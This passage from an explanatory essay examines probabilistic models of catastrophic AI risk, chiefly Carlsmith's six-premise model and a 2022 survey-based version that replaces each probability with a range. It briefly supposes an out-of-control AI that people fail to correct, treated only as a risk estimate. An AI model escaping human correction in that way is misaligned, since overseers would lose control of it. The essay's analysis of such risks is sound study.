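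A different kind of model keeps Carlsmith's structure but replaces each single probability with a range. A health economist published one on the EA Forum in 2022, using answers from 42 people, 14 of whom called themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps but had no 2070 deadline. The model's best estimate of the risk from an out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, and under the model the true risk was more likely than not below 3%. These figures were surprisingly low, since the respondents' own estimates were mostly between 10% and 50%.

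As a simpler example, suppose each of six premises is equally likely to have a true probability of 30% or 90%. The average for each is 60%, and multiplying the six averages gives a risk of 4.7%. But in about two-thirds of the possible combinations, at least three premises are at 30%, which makes the risk 2% or less. The average is higher because a few combinations have a much higher risk, up to 53% when all six premises are at 90%.

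Both numbers are correct. The typical world in this example has a risk of about 2%, but someone who doesn't know which world they are in should put the chance of catastrophe at 4.7%. Out of 6,400 of these worlds, about 300 would end in catastrophe, and five-sixths of those would come from the riskier third. The 1.6% describes a typical world, so it doesn't correct Carlsmith's 5%. The economist accepted that a low typical risk doesn't make the danger negligible, and wanted funders to spend much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk world or a low-risk one.

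The example also assumes that the six premises vary independently. If they are instead all at 30% or all at 90%, depending on which outlook is right, the average rises from 4.7% to 27%. Carlsmith had tried something similar in a rough model that sampled from ranges for his premises. It gave a slightly narrower spread than his 1% to 40%, but he warned that it missed some correlations.

One commenter called the 2022 essay's insight great but said it applied best to Carlsmith's model, which is unusually conjunctive, and pointed to disjunctive arguments by Soares and others. The economist replied that these were strong philosophical arguments but not models that anyone could put numbers into. A search of two discussion forums had found eleven usable models, which were Carlsmith's own and ten reviews that kept his structure. The economist found it strange that people worried about AI felt so little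 pressure to lay out their models. The commenter guessed that doing so was very difficult because the routes to disaster overlap and nobody can assume they are independent.

The reply is a fair complaint about the pessimists and a good reason to start with Carlsmith's structure, but it doesn't show that the structure is complete. However widely the ranges for the six premises vary, any route to catastrophe outside them adds nothing to the estimate. In the simple example, adding a separate route with a 5% risk in every world would raise the typical world's risk from about 2% to about 7%, and no world's risk would be below 5%. This kind of model produces low-risk worlds because one unlikely premise is enough to make catastrophe unlikely, but a second route doesn't depend on that premise.

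The survey also suggests that better evidence would matter most on whether people could correct a misbehaving AI. The self-described experts gave about a three-in-four chance that people would fail, while the other respondents gave about even odds. That difference accounted for almost all of the gap between the two groups' overall estimates. Their answers to most of the other questions, including how hard alignment would be, were similar.
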